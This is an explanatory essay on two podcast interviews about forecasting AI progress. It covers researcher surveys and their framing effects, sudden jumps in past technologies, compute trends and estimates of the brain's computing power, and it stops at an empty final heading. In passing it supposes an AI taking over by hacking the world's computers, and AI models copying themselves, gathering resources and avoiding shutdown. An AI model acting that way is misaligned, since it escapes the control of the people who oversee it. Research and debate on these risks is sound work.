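# Two 80,000 Hours Podcast interviews on forecasting AI, with Katja Grace and Danny Hernandez

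## The two interviews and the question they share

Forecasting progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating what machines will be able to do, and when. Two episodes of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, an interview programme from a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do a lot of good, are about how to do this well. Episode 40, *How well can we actually predict the future?* by Wiblin and Harris (2018), came out on 21 August 2018. In it, Robert Wiblin, then the nonprofit's director of research, talks to Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California. Episode 78, *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* by Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), came out on 22 May 2020. In it, Wiblin's colleague Arden Koehler talks to Danny Hernandez, a research scientist at OpenAI, the AI laboratory that later released ChatGPT.

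Both interviews deal with the question of what evidence could show how fast AI will advance. Grace was candid about how little her own research had settled it, telling Wiblin that her views on when advanced AI would arrive were about as uninformed as those of someone who didn't study the matter all the time. She and Hernandez offered opinions about which facts are worth collecting, and some of those facts.

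### The guests and their work

Grace came to the subject from philosophy. At the Australian National University she wrote a thesis on anthropic reasoning, the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist as observers. She then began a philosophy doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University but left to work on forecasting AI. By 2018 she was best known as lead author of a survey that asked researchers in machine learning (the branch of AI in which computers learn tasks from examples) when machines would outdo people. Her website, *Katja Grace*, lists her as a researcher on the future impacts of AI and a co-founder of AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports predictions from 2,778 researchers in a new round of the survey, run in October 2023. Two years later she answered common questions about the survey on the AI Impacts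 blog.

Hernandez learned forecasting in business, at Twitch, a website where people watch each other play video games. He started there as an analyst and became a data scientist. After reading two books on prediction and measurement, he began asking product managers how likely they thought their predictions were to come true, which did not feel normal at the company. To make the habit stick, he built an exercise in calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Commercial versions mostly used trivia, but in his, staff guessed figures from Twitch's own history before seeing the answers. He recalls that about a hundred of the company's thousand or so employees took it within a day, and that 97% said they would recommend it to a colleague.

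He went on to advise Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, on attaching forecasts to its grants. He then joined OpenAI because a forecaster needs time with good experts, the best experts are busy, and a laboratory has many of them. In 2020 he was on OpenAI's Foresight team, which studied broad trends in machine learning. By the time he spoke to Spencer Greenberg for Clearer Thinking's *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023), he had also been an early researcher at Anthropic, a rival laboratory, and had shifted his focus to alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people want.

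These backgrounds partly explain why the two looked at such different evidence. In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, a 2021 podcast interview, Grace told Filan that AI Impacts leaned towards history partly because she was not equipped to run projects deep inside machine learning. Hernandez could train models himself at OpenAI.

### Grace's case for trying

Grace argues that people who want AI to go well have to choose projects now, and that the right projects depend on what is coming. In 2018 she could imagine a single system taking over the world, a great many systems with no aims of their own doing something strange over a long period, or new weapons, and she thought nobody understood the possibilities well. In the conversation with Filan, she said that if AI is likely to start improving itself very quickly, anything people want in place afterwards has to be ready beforehand,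 but if progress is slow, they can plan differently.

Almost nobody was working on AI forecasting. AI Impacts had existed for about three years and had the equivalent of two full-time staff, and Grace could not name anyone else who forecast AI full-time. She compared this with climate change, which she thought was probably the less severe problem. Wiblin said hundreds of millions of dollars went into predicting the climate, and Grace agreed that AI warranted effort on roughly that scale. She inferred that people should learn a lot from early work on AI for the effort it takes, because so little has been done.

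Grace thought nobody had done it because people had drawn the wrong lesson from earlier attempts. Most of these consisted of somebody making up a year on a single occasion, though she allowed that the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil had put in more thought. The guesses looked embarrassing, so observers concluded that forecasting AI was hopeless, though most of the guessers had hardly tried.

She also thought people underrate how much they can predict. Anyone can say roughly what the climate of Oxford will be like in five years, but nobody takes credit for it because it is easy, and a forecasting tournament would never include it for the same reason. People do struggle in tournaments, but on questions selected for being hard. The questions that matter about AI were not selected this way, so some may turn out to be easy. Grace gave the example of chess. Programs improved by small steps over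 decades, and she believed an observer could have seen long in advance that they were approaching the level of the best human players.

AI Impacts therefore broke down questions that were too large to answer, such as when human-level AI will arrive. It listed the kinds of evidence that might bear on the question, then split each of those until it reached something one person could find out. The resulting projects could look odd to outsiders. At the time of the interview a colleague, Tegan McCaslin, was trying to establish how smart pigeons are, and Grace admitted she had forgotten how that connected to anything. A later project looked into whether decent cotton gins existed before Eli Whitney's. Grace defended such work to Filan by saying that a reader who disagrees with her about everything else can still learn a fact about cotton gins and use it.

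The climate in the Oxford example is easy to predict because it barely changes in five years. AI trends involve quantities that are changing, so a forecaster who extends one has to assume that whatever drives it will continue. Wiblin added that even with a good trend line, one still has to know at what point along it a machine gains a given ability. These difficulties don't refute Grace's claim, which was only that the easy parts would give some structure on which to build the harder ones. But they do mean she had shown that the inputs to AI are tractable to forecast, not the date of its arrival.

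The claim that AI forecasting is neglected is more clearly out of date, because more people and organisations now do it. In 2018 Wiblin asked whether anyone had put these questions to superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and Grace thought somebody might be working on it. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* collected predictions from AI experts, superforecasters and the general public. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a joint analysis with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, examines a survey of forecasts for that year.

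### Hernandez's case for measuring

Hernandez began with an argument he kept hearing. One group said AI was the most important technology anyone was working on and that everybody should pay attention to it. Another wanted to discuss only what AI could currently do, and regarded talk of the future as unscientific. He thought the two groups hardly disagreed, since the first was describing what AI might do later and the second what it already did. They talked past each other, and a politician or student listening had no way to judge between them.

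He had some sympathy for the second group's discomfort. He said science engages with existing evidence, whereas forecasting constantly has to use weak evidence and has different norms. He used measurement to bring the two together. Sceptics can accept a measurement because it is a fact about the present, and if someone repeats it over enough years, forecasters can extend the trend. He called extending a trend, with some idea of what would stop it, one of the most reliable ways to forecast anything. He also expected most people to trust this method more readily than a panel of superforecasters, although he found such panels convincing.

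AI progress is hard to measure. Hernandez's example of good measurement was a company's accounts, where revenue and costs are numbers that everyone agrees on and that directly determine profit, which is what the company cares about. AI progress has no equivalent, and he called it one of the fuzziest things he had ever tried to measure. His team settled for proxies, which are countable quantities that contribute to progress. They wrote up the results as short blog posts for readers with no technical training. Two of his colleagues, Greg Brockman and Jack Clark, had testified on AI before committees of the US Congress.

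People can accept the same measurement and still disagree about what it implies. Koehler pressed Hernandez on whether his first result, on the growth of computation, pointed to faster or slower progress in future. He conceded that it could support either, depending on what a person believed beforehand, but he asked that the measurement appear somewhere in the argument. His second suggestion may do more to stop people talking past each other. He proposed that someone who believes progress is fast should describe in advance what the next five years would have to look like to persuade them that it is slow, and that someone who believes it is slow should do the reverse.

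### The basic terms

Nearly all the systems that Grace and Hernandez discuss are neural networks, which are programs made up of many simple units in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the units before it, multiplies each by a weight (a number that sets how much that connection counts), adds up the results and passes a new number on. The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are bad. During training, a procedure compares the network's answers with the right ones and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this over a very large number of examples.

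After training, the weights stay fixed and the network is run on new material. Training is a large upfront expense, while each run is cheap but may happen billions of times, so running the network can cost more in total. Wiblin gave the example of a Google system that reads images for its maps, which the company has to train at length and can then apply to street after street. Hernandez recalled that Google once calculated that if about a fifth of searches came in by voice, running the speech system would force it to double its data centres. He thought one reason companies will pay so much for training is that they expect to use the result on that scale.

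He counted all this work in floating-point operations, each a single addition, subtraction or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. Multiplying a signal of 2.0 by a weight of 0.3 is one operation, and adding the product to a running total is another. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It is a convenient measure because it means the same thing for a network that plays Go as for one that translates French.

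Moore's law began as an observation about the number of transistors on a chip, but here it means the long-run trend for the computation a dollar buys to double about every two years, which is a factor of 32 in ten years and about a thousand in twenty. Hernandez used it to show what extrapolating a trend can do. In the 1960s, when a computer filled a large room, someone who knew that the trend would last could have estimated roughly when a computer would fit on a desk, then in a pocket, and when it would be cheap enough for everybody to want one. Koehler was not sure that cheaper computation was enough to predict the smartphone, and the trend indeed doesn't predict features such as touch screens. Hernandez answered that people at DARPA, the US military's research agency, did reason in this way and were right about the most important thing. He added that the rate matters enormously, because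 with a slower doubling the pocket computer might have been 500 years away.

Both interviews also discuss AlexNet, a 2012 network that recognised what photographs show. It was tested on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Until then the best systems relied on rules that experts had written by hand. AlexNet was simpler and took fewer people to build, and Hernandez recalled that it reached about 79% accuracy, some 10 to 15 percentage points above its predecessors. It ran on a desktop computer with two graphics processors, chips that do many similar calculations at once. A keen video-game player might own a similar machine. The main ideas behind AlexNet had been around for ten or twenty years, and Hernandez thought they had lacked only enough computation.

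That remark distinguishes two of the three drivers of progress that he and his colleagues named: compute, algorithms and data. Compute can grow because chips get cheaper or because somebody spends more on them. Algorithms are the design of the network and the procedure that trains it. An improvement can be as simple as letting a layer's input skip ahead to a later layer. Data is the examples a system learns from, and progress can mean collecting more of them or needing fewer. Systems in 2020 needed so many that one might play the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes to master a game such as Go or StarCraft.

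The three drivers change at different speeds. Companies could buy up graphics processors, or turn existing ones over to AI, within months, while a new researcher takes years to train. The drivers are also hard to tell apart when a new system beats an old one. The cause may be a better method, more examples or just a larger budget, and a reader who does not know how much compute each system used cannot tell which. Hernandez therefore wanted to measure the drivers one at a time.

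The two guests relied on three kinds of evidence. The first is expert judgement from Grace's 2016 survey, in which the combined answers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 45 years. The second is historical trends, including sudden jumps in older technologies and the 300,000-fold growth in the compute used for the largest AI training runs between 2012 and 2018. The third is an experiment in which Hernandez retrained networks to match AlexNet's 2012 performance and found that the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 25.

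## What a survey of AI researchers can and cannot show

When Grace began her survey of AI researchers, she did not know whether their answers would be informative. Earlier polls had produced such different dates that most respondents had to be wrong. An average can still be useful if the errors partly cancel out, as they do when many people guess the number of jellybeans in a jar. In the episode by Wiblin and Harris, she said it had been an open question whether this would happen with dates for AI. She did not expect researchers to name the right year, but she thought they might be able to tell whether AI was three years away or fifty.

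### How the survey worked

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey sent to everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The team contacted 1,634 researchers, and 352 (21%) replied. People with strong views are more likely to answer surveys, so the team paid respondents, kept the survey to about 12 minutes and left its subject out of the invitation.

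Grace was proudest of how her team tested the survey questions. They sat with trial respondents and asked after each question what they thought it meant. Some had completely misunderstood; for instance, they hadn't noticed that a question was now about superintelligence rather than human-level AI. The team rewrote the questions and retested them over several rounds. It then assigned questions and wordings at random to compare the answers to different versions.

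The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three estimates, each pairing a year with a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 10% probability of HLMI after 9 years and 50% after 45.

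Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) combined the 2016 answers by a different method and got 2058 for HLMI, close to the original result. But they give 2059 as the 2016 survey's forecast for an AI-written bestseller, ten years later than the original paper does.

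Respondents also disagreed enormously, which the average doesn't show. Some were nearly certain of HLMI within 15 years, and others gave it almost no chance within a century. Yet when Grace's team asked respondents how much they differed from the typical researcher, the most common answer was "not much".

Some of the disagreement was regional. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia collectively gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. Grace had heard that American researchers might fear looking naive if they sounded optimistic, but she was not confident of this, and she allowed that AI might just be going well in China. Wiblin pointed out that if Americans all read the same things, surveying more of them adds little information but still pulls the average date towards theirs.

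The survey's median respondent also gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad" (e.g. human extinction) and a 20% chance that it would be extremely good. Grace trusted researchers more to judge whether a risk was realistic for the systems they build than to predict dates. The 5% figure is fairly robust. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey, she reports that the median has never fallen below 5% in her surveys. In 2023 it was also 5% among respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of such machines, so the figure can't be explained by alarmed researchers being more likely to respond. However, Zhang's team found a median of 2% in 2019.

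### Every task or every job

Grace's team found a very large framing effect, which is a change in people's answers that comes from the wording of a question and not from its content. The team asked some respondents about the full automation of labour, the point when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. These respondents' combined answer gave a 50% chance of this within 122 years, compared with 45 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

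These answers are inconsistent. Jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every job. Full automation of labour should become possible no later than HLMI, and the chance of it within 45 years should be at least 50%. The respondents put it 77 years after HLMI. Grace said people who see the two questions side by side often agree that the jobs are a subset of the tasks.

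Grace had several possible explanations but no firm view. The word "task" may make people think of something that takes five minutes, whereas a surgeon has to follow a larger plan over many hours. The question about full automation also came after questions about particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), which made people think more concretely. One researcher had predicted the gap in an early interview. He thought people took "human level" to mean a person with no special skills, and so could expect human-level AI in 20 years and AI that does research in 60. The survey's definition ruled this reading out, but Grace doubted that people read definitions carefully.

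Grace and colleagues found that the gap remained in 2023, when researchers put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2047 and of full automation at 2116. They still could not explain the gap. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which could account for some of the difference. As a third approach, they asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they joined it. Extending that progress gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This is weak support for the earlier date, because a single area could reach human level long before machines can do everything.

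### Years and probabilities

The other framing effect concerns the direction of the question. Half the respondents received probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half received numbers of years and estimated how likely the event was by then. Someone who believes the event has a 50% chance of happening within 30 years should express the same belief either way.

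Respondents' forecasts depend on how the question is worded. In 2016, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years gave waits for HLMI about 29% shorter than those who were given years and asked for probabilities, according to the regression in the original paper. Zhang's team found a 57% difference in 2019. In 2023, the 50% date was 17 years away with one wording and 34 with the other. Grace's team saw the same pattern for narrow tasks, such as building with Lego, and among online workers recruited from outside the field. The effect therefore probably comes more from how people handle probabilities than from what they know about AI.

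Grace speculated that people like to give low probabilities whenever they can. If they were asked how likely something is within 50 years, they would say it is unlikely. If they were asked when it will have a 50% chance of having happened, they would choose a date that feels remote, such as 50 years from now. Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate forecasts, so her team averaged the answers to both.

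Earlier surveys had mostly asked for a year given a probability, and Grace noted that they also asked about tasks and not occupations. Of the four combinations in her survey, this one produces the soonest dates. For example, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, asked for years, and got a median of 2040 for a 50% chance. Its definition mentioned professions, which doesn't quite fit Grace's description, but it required only that a machine do most of them as well as a typical person, which is easier to achieve than HLMI as she defined it. Of its 170 responses, 72 came from people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, a group Grace had found to be reliably more optimistic. The later dates in Grace's 2016 survey are therefore poor evidence that experts had become more pessimistic.

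### Two folk beliefs about forecasts

Wiblin asked about the common belief that experts always say AI is 20 years away. He estimated from the survey's graph that only a fifth of respondents put the 50% mark between 15 and 30 years away, so the belief is false if it means that everybody gives about the same date.

The belief has more support as a claim about averages over time. In a collection of public predictions that AI Impacts had taken over, the median was about 30 years away in both the earlier and the later half of the data. The few predictions from before 1980 were shorter, perhaps 15 or 20 years. Grace also recalled a median of 50 years in a 1972 poll of computer scientists by Donald Michie, an early AI researcher. That median is uncertain because the percentages Müller and Bostrom reproduce from the poll add up to only 62.

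A forecast that always puts AI the same number of years away can be reasonable. Somebody who knows only that AI has not arrived might give it the same chance of arriving each year. If that chance is 2.3%, the date by which AI is 50% likely to have arrived is always about 30 years away. Grace agreed that a reasonable starting assumption could lead to such forecasts, but she doubted that forecasters had reasoned it through.

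Grace rejected the belief that people predict AI will arrive just within their own lifetimes. Researchers had compared predictions with the forecasters' life expectancies and found little connection. If the theory were right, senior researchers in her own survey should also have named earlier dates, but seniority did not predict the answers.

### Did the answers shorten?

Grace concluded that asking researchers directly for a date yields only "a small amount of evidence". Answers that change so much with the wording can't reflect a settled view, and she thought most respondents gave their answers little thought during the survey. Still, 39% said they had previously thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. If AI were very close, Grace expected researchers to give earlier and more consistent dates, so distant dates were some evidence that it was not.

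The forecasts hardly changed for several years. Zhang's team got 2060 in 2019, using a slightly weaker definition. The team also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. Among the 49 it could match, the forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that could be chance in so small a group. In 2022 the forecast was again 2060. By 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had fallen 13 years to 2047.

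Grace predicted this direction, but the answers were still inconsistent in 2023 because both framing effects were still there. She ran another survey in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that its results were coming soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still gave the HLMI date from the 2023 survey.

### Forecasts that have come due

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, and respondents expected 20 of them within ten years. Grace told Wiblin that people could check these predictions later, even if nobody knew how much to trust them. The table gives the year in which respondents thought each milestone would have a 50% chance of being feasible.

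| Milestone | 2016 forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Uncertain; people were still much better in mid-2018 |
| Translate about as well as a fluent but untrained person | 2024 | Reached |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Reached |
| Do a truck driver's whole job better and more cheaply | 2027 | Partly; driverless trucks carry freight on some routes |
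| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | Reached |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish, and choose which to prove | 2059 | Proofs reached; choosing the theorems is less clear |

The respondents made good forecasts about translation and essay writing, which language models now handle routinely. They were badly wrong about mathematics, and they also got the order wrong, expecting machines to replace truck drivers about three decades before machines could do research mathematics.

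In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked again when AI would be able to prove publishable theorems, and also when it would be able to solve long-standing open problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of reaching these milestones within 22 and 27 years, respectively. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software that checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

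In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported Alpöge's account that he guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end, so Claude did not produce the proof alone. But Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that a Claude model found the core of another major result, a faster method for the central logic problem 3-SAT, with no human input.

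Forecasts published about a year before the Riemann proof were only a little bolder. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 30% or lower. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports a median forecast of 20% for AI substantially helping to solve a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030.

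In 2023, researchers gave AI an even chance of solving certain kinds of mathematics problems within 27 years, and AI solved such problems in three. That forecast left some chance of early success, and no single event can refute a 20% forecast, but the results still count against the one ability that Grace hoped researchers had. Distant dates for HLMI are therefore weaker evidence that it is far off than she supposed in 2018. Forecasters also cannot simply move every date earlier, because the 2016 respondents expected AI to master Angry Birds by 2019, and people were still well ahead in 2018.

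Shorter-term forecasts have a mixed record. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for 2025 was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. These forecasters were unusually bullish, with half expecting HLMI by 2030. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, forecasters underestimated progress. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, OpenAI's o3 scored 24% by the end of 2024, already beating the median forecast for the end of 2025.

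### Getting more out of experts

Grace thought AI experts could still be useful in combination with other methods, and Hernandez had practical suggestions for this. In the episode by Koehler and colleagues, he said that a leader who always knew which experts to listen to would have solved the whole problem of leadership. He tested his understanding of an expert's view by summarising it and seeing whether the expert said the summary was basically right. A decision-maker who can do this for several experts can judge each argument and give it some weight, and is less likely to regret following advice they didn't understand. A 12-minute survey collects dates without the arguments behind them, so a decision-maker can't judge the answers in this way.

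Track records are another way to choose which experts to trust. Hernandez imagined an epidemiologist who had predicted the course of COVID-19 in many cities and so stood out from the rest. But urgent decisions rarely leave time to build such a record. Grace and her colleagues hoped the ten-year milestones in their 2016 survey would eventually show which experts were reliable, but someone making a decision in 2018 could not wait for the results.

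Calibration training gives much faster feedback because people state how sure they are, see the answer at once and repeat. Hernandez said that most people become well calibrated within two or three hours. Someone forecasting only their own projects might need two years to discover that they are overconfident, and would probably give up first. Koehler asked whether guessing figures from Twitch's past, as Hernandez's colleagues did, prepares people to predict the future. Hernandez thought it mattered more that the questions came from the field they cared about. But he also wanted research on whether calibration in one field carries over to others, since nearly all the studies used trivia. His evidence was that staff liked the exercise and became more comfortable making forecasts, which doesn't show that their forecasts about new products improved.

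He also thought people spend too long arguing about how likely something is before asking how likely it would have to be to change what they do. If a precaution is worth taking at a 1% chance of disaster, people who put the chance at 5% and people who put it at 20% can agree to take it. Koehler objected that the right threshold may depend on costs nobody knows, and he accepted that questions would remain. In the 2016 survey, the chance of HLMI reached 10% in 9 years, while the chance of full automation of labour took 20 years to reach 10%. The difference between the two wordings doesn't matter to somebody who would act on a 5% chance of HLMI within 20 years, but it does matter to somebody who would act only on a 10% chance within ten years.

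When there is too little evidence to give a probability, Hernandez suggested deciding in advance which event would prompt action. Allan Dafoe, a co-author of the 2016 survey, had decided to work on AI policy once a machine beat the best people at Go. Koehler worried that when such an event happens, people might decide it was less impressive than they had expected. Hernandez suggested treating the trigger as an 80% or 90% commitment. Without one, he said, people tend to believe they expected whatever happens.

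Triggers may do less to settle disputes between people. In 80,000 Hours' *What superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist Ezra Karger describes a study of 22 people, some of whom put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 25% and others at 0.1%. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and forecast how events before 2030 would change their minds. Learning the answer to the most informative question would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. One possible trigger was an independent finding that AI models could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance.

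## What past technologies and hardware trends show

Research on forecasting has found that experts often do worse than simple models, such as a straight line drawn through past data. In the episode by Wiblin and Harris, Grace took this as evidence that simple models are useful, though people usually take it as a criticism of experts. By 2018 she thought it more promising to collect facts about past trends than to get experts to think harder, and she called her well-known survey "kind of a weird thing" for AI Impacts to have done.

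Extending a past trend gives a wrong forecast if the technology suddenly jumps ahead of it. Many people expect AI to jump, because someone might discover the key algorithm for intelligence or AI might start improving itself. AI Impacts therefore investigated how often other technologies had jumped.

### Sudden jumps in other technologies

A discontinuity is a sudden jump in a technology's performance, and AI Impacts measures its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. In a made-up example from the group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year reaches 800 with a new invention. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

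In 2018 Grace had the impression that big jumps were rare. She knew of four that were each worth more than ten years' progress. The largest was nuclear weapons, which she put at 6,000 years. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. Next came high-temperature superconductors, at about 100 years. Superconductors conduct electricity with no resistance once they are cold enough, and a theory seemed to rule this out at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found a new class of superconductors, and a year later one worked at over 90 degrees above absolute zero. The other two jumps were jet-propelled cars and aeroplanes.

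The group finished its count in April 2020, after examining 38 trends. Ten events had each caused a clear jump of more than a century of progress, and another 53 had caused smaller or less clear ones. The estimate for nuclear weapons rose to about 7,000 years and the estimate for superconductors to 140. The Pyramid of Djoser, built in Egypt around 2650 BC, replaced nuclear weapons as the largest jump. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the tallest structures had taken seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to 13 before the pyramid reached 62.5. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* puts the jump at about 9,000 years.

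These sizes depend heavily on the choice of comparison. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structures ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for freestanding structures still standing at the time. Grace left it out of her ten clear cases but included the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was some 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth rate was rising the way records of British warships suggest. That faster curve implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, but by many measures nobody built a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

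About a third of the trends contained at least one large, clear jump. This is an upper limit for technology in general, because AI Impacts had picked trends it thought likely to contain jumps. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had believed, but still not very common. She had told Wiblin that the best argument against a jump in AI was that jumps don't usually happen, and this finding slightly weakens that argument.

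In fifteen of the trends in the study, the rate of progress changed sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, went from rising 0.41 degrees a year to rising 5.7 degrees a year. For forecasters, a jump may therefore be a warning of faster progress to come, although Grace described this as a quick observation that needed checking.

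Forecasters could even have predicted some of the jumps by extending a trend line. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, which was far faster than any plane. Rockets had been improving faster than planes for some time but could not yet cross an ocean. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to reach a very high speed to travel that far. Anyone following the speed of rockets, and not just the speed record for delivering a weapon across the Atlantic, could have seen that the record would leap as soon as rockets had the range.

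Only two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither jumped ahead by more than ten years. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, was only a few years ahead of the trend in its contest, though that trend covered just two years. Wiblin suggested that a completely new kind of algorithm might do for AI what nuclear fission did for explosives. Grace replied that people invent new algorithms for many things, and that the improvements usually seemed small to her.

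### Feedback loops

The best-known argument for a jump in AI is the intelligence explosion, in which AI that is good at AI research builds better AI, which is even better at AI research, and so on. Grace thought the usual version of this argument was missing a step, because the existence of a feedback loop doesn't show how fast it will run. Feedback loops are common and don't usually lead to explosions. People already use tools to make better tools, and the economy has grown faster over the long run as a result, but the change is gradual on a human timescale.

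How fast AI improves depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability also doubles the amount of research it can do in a year, and that the first doubling takes one year. If each further doubling needs three times as much research as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows. If each needs only one and a half times as much, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, and in theory ability would become infinite within four years. Grace's impression was that people in research generally had been putting in ever more effort for linear results. She expected AI to speed research up, but not without limit.

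The researchers Grace's team surveyed in 2016 were divided on whether the intelligence explosion argument was broadly correct. Twelve percent put the chance above 80%, 17% put it between 60% and 80%, and 21% thought it was about even. The rest thought the argument was probably wrong. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty.

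OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, provides direct evidence about the loop. It estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents' performance was uneven, however. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models.

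Someone who shares Grace's doubts could point out that AI can finish many tasks without speeding up research much, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and the rest can delay everything. If AI did half of a laboratory's work instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, research would go at most twice as fast. But the share of work that AI can do is growing quickly. At 90%, the limit would be ten times as fast, and at 100%, human work would no longer limit the pace. The economy, Grace's example of a slow loop, has always depended on human workers, whose numbers grow slowly, whereas a company can add AI workers as fast as it can get chips.

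Grace was right that a feedback loop need not lead to an explosion. The outcome depends on the balance between how much of the research AI does and how much harder the research gets. The OpenAI figures are consistent with her view, because they show that AI is doing more of the research but don't measure how much harder it is getting. In 2018, however, she had to reason from other technologies, where jumps are uncommon. Measurements of AI research itself now deserve more weight than that comparison, and they make a rapid speed-up more plausible than it was then.

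### The price of a brain's worth of hardware

AI Impacts also tried to forecast AI from the cost of hardware. If researchers knew how much computing the human brain does, and how fast computing was getting cheaper, they could work out when a brain's worth of hardware would cost no more than a human worker.

Past estimates of the brain's computing power differed by a factor of about ten billion. If the price of computation halves every two years, the highest estimate implies that brain-level computing will become affordable about 66 years later than the lowest does. The estimates varied so much because nobody knows which events in the brain count as calculations. Calculations might happen only when one neuron signals to another, or complicated processing might also happen inside each neuron.

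Grace and her colleagues avoided the problem by measuring communication. Moving messages between the parts of a large computer often limits its speed. Engineers test this by having the computer store a huge network of points joined by lines, called edges, and counting how many edges it can follow in a second. AI Impacts estimated the brain's rate from the signals passing between its neurons and got between 0.18 and 6.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> traversed edges per second, about the same as the biggest supercomputers of the time.

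Hardware of that power cost roughly $5,000 to $200,000 an hour to run, which Grace compared with $100 an hour for an expensive human worker. The hardware was therefore 50 to 2,000 times too expensive, a gap that Moore's law would close in 11 to 22 years. She also gave a 30% chance that hardware had already passed the human level, because the brain may do much less computing than the estimate implies.

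The estimate is uncertain even if the team counted the brain's signals correctly, because nobody is sure how much information each signal carries, and a machine that can pass as many messages as a brain won't necessarily think as well as one. The price trend was also surprisingly hard to measure. Grace found two people who had kept public records of it, and both had lost interest in about 2014. On one website, the listed performance of the same computer changed by a factor of five because the site had redefined its benchmark.

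Even a perfect estimate would only show when enough hardware becomes affordable, and someone would still have to write the software. Grace thought the result should make people somewhat more confident that software was the obstacle, since the hardware was nearly sufficient. But anyone still convinced that hardware mattered most should expect AI soon.

She used the same figure to assess the fear that an AI could take over by hacking into the world's computers. She calculated that all the hardware on Earth would have given it the equivalent of only 100 to 1,000 extra brains. That result is no longer very reassuring because there is far more hardware now. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power alone grew about 17-fold during 2024 and 2025.

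### The growth of training compute

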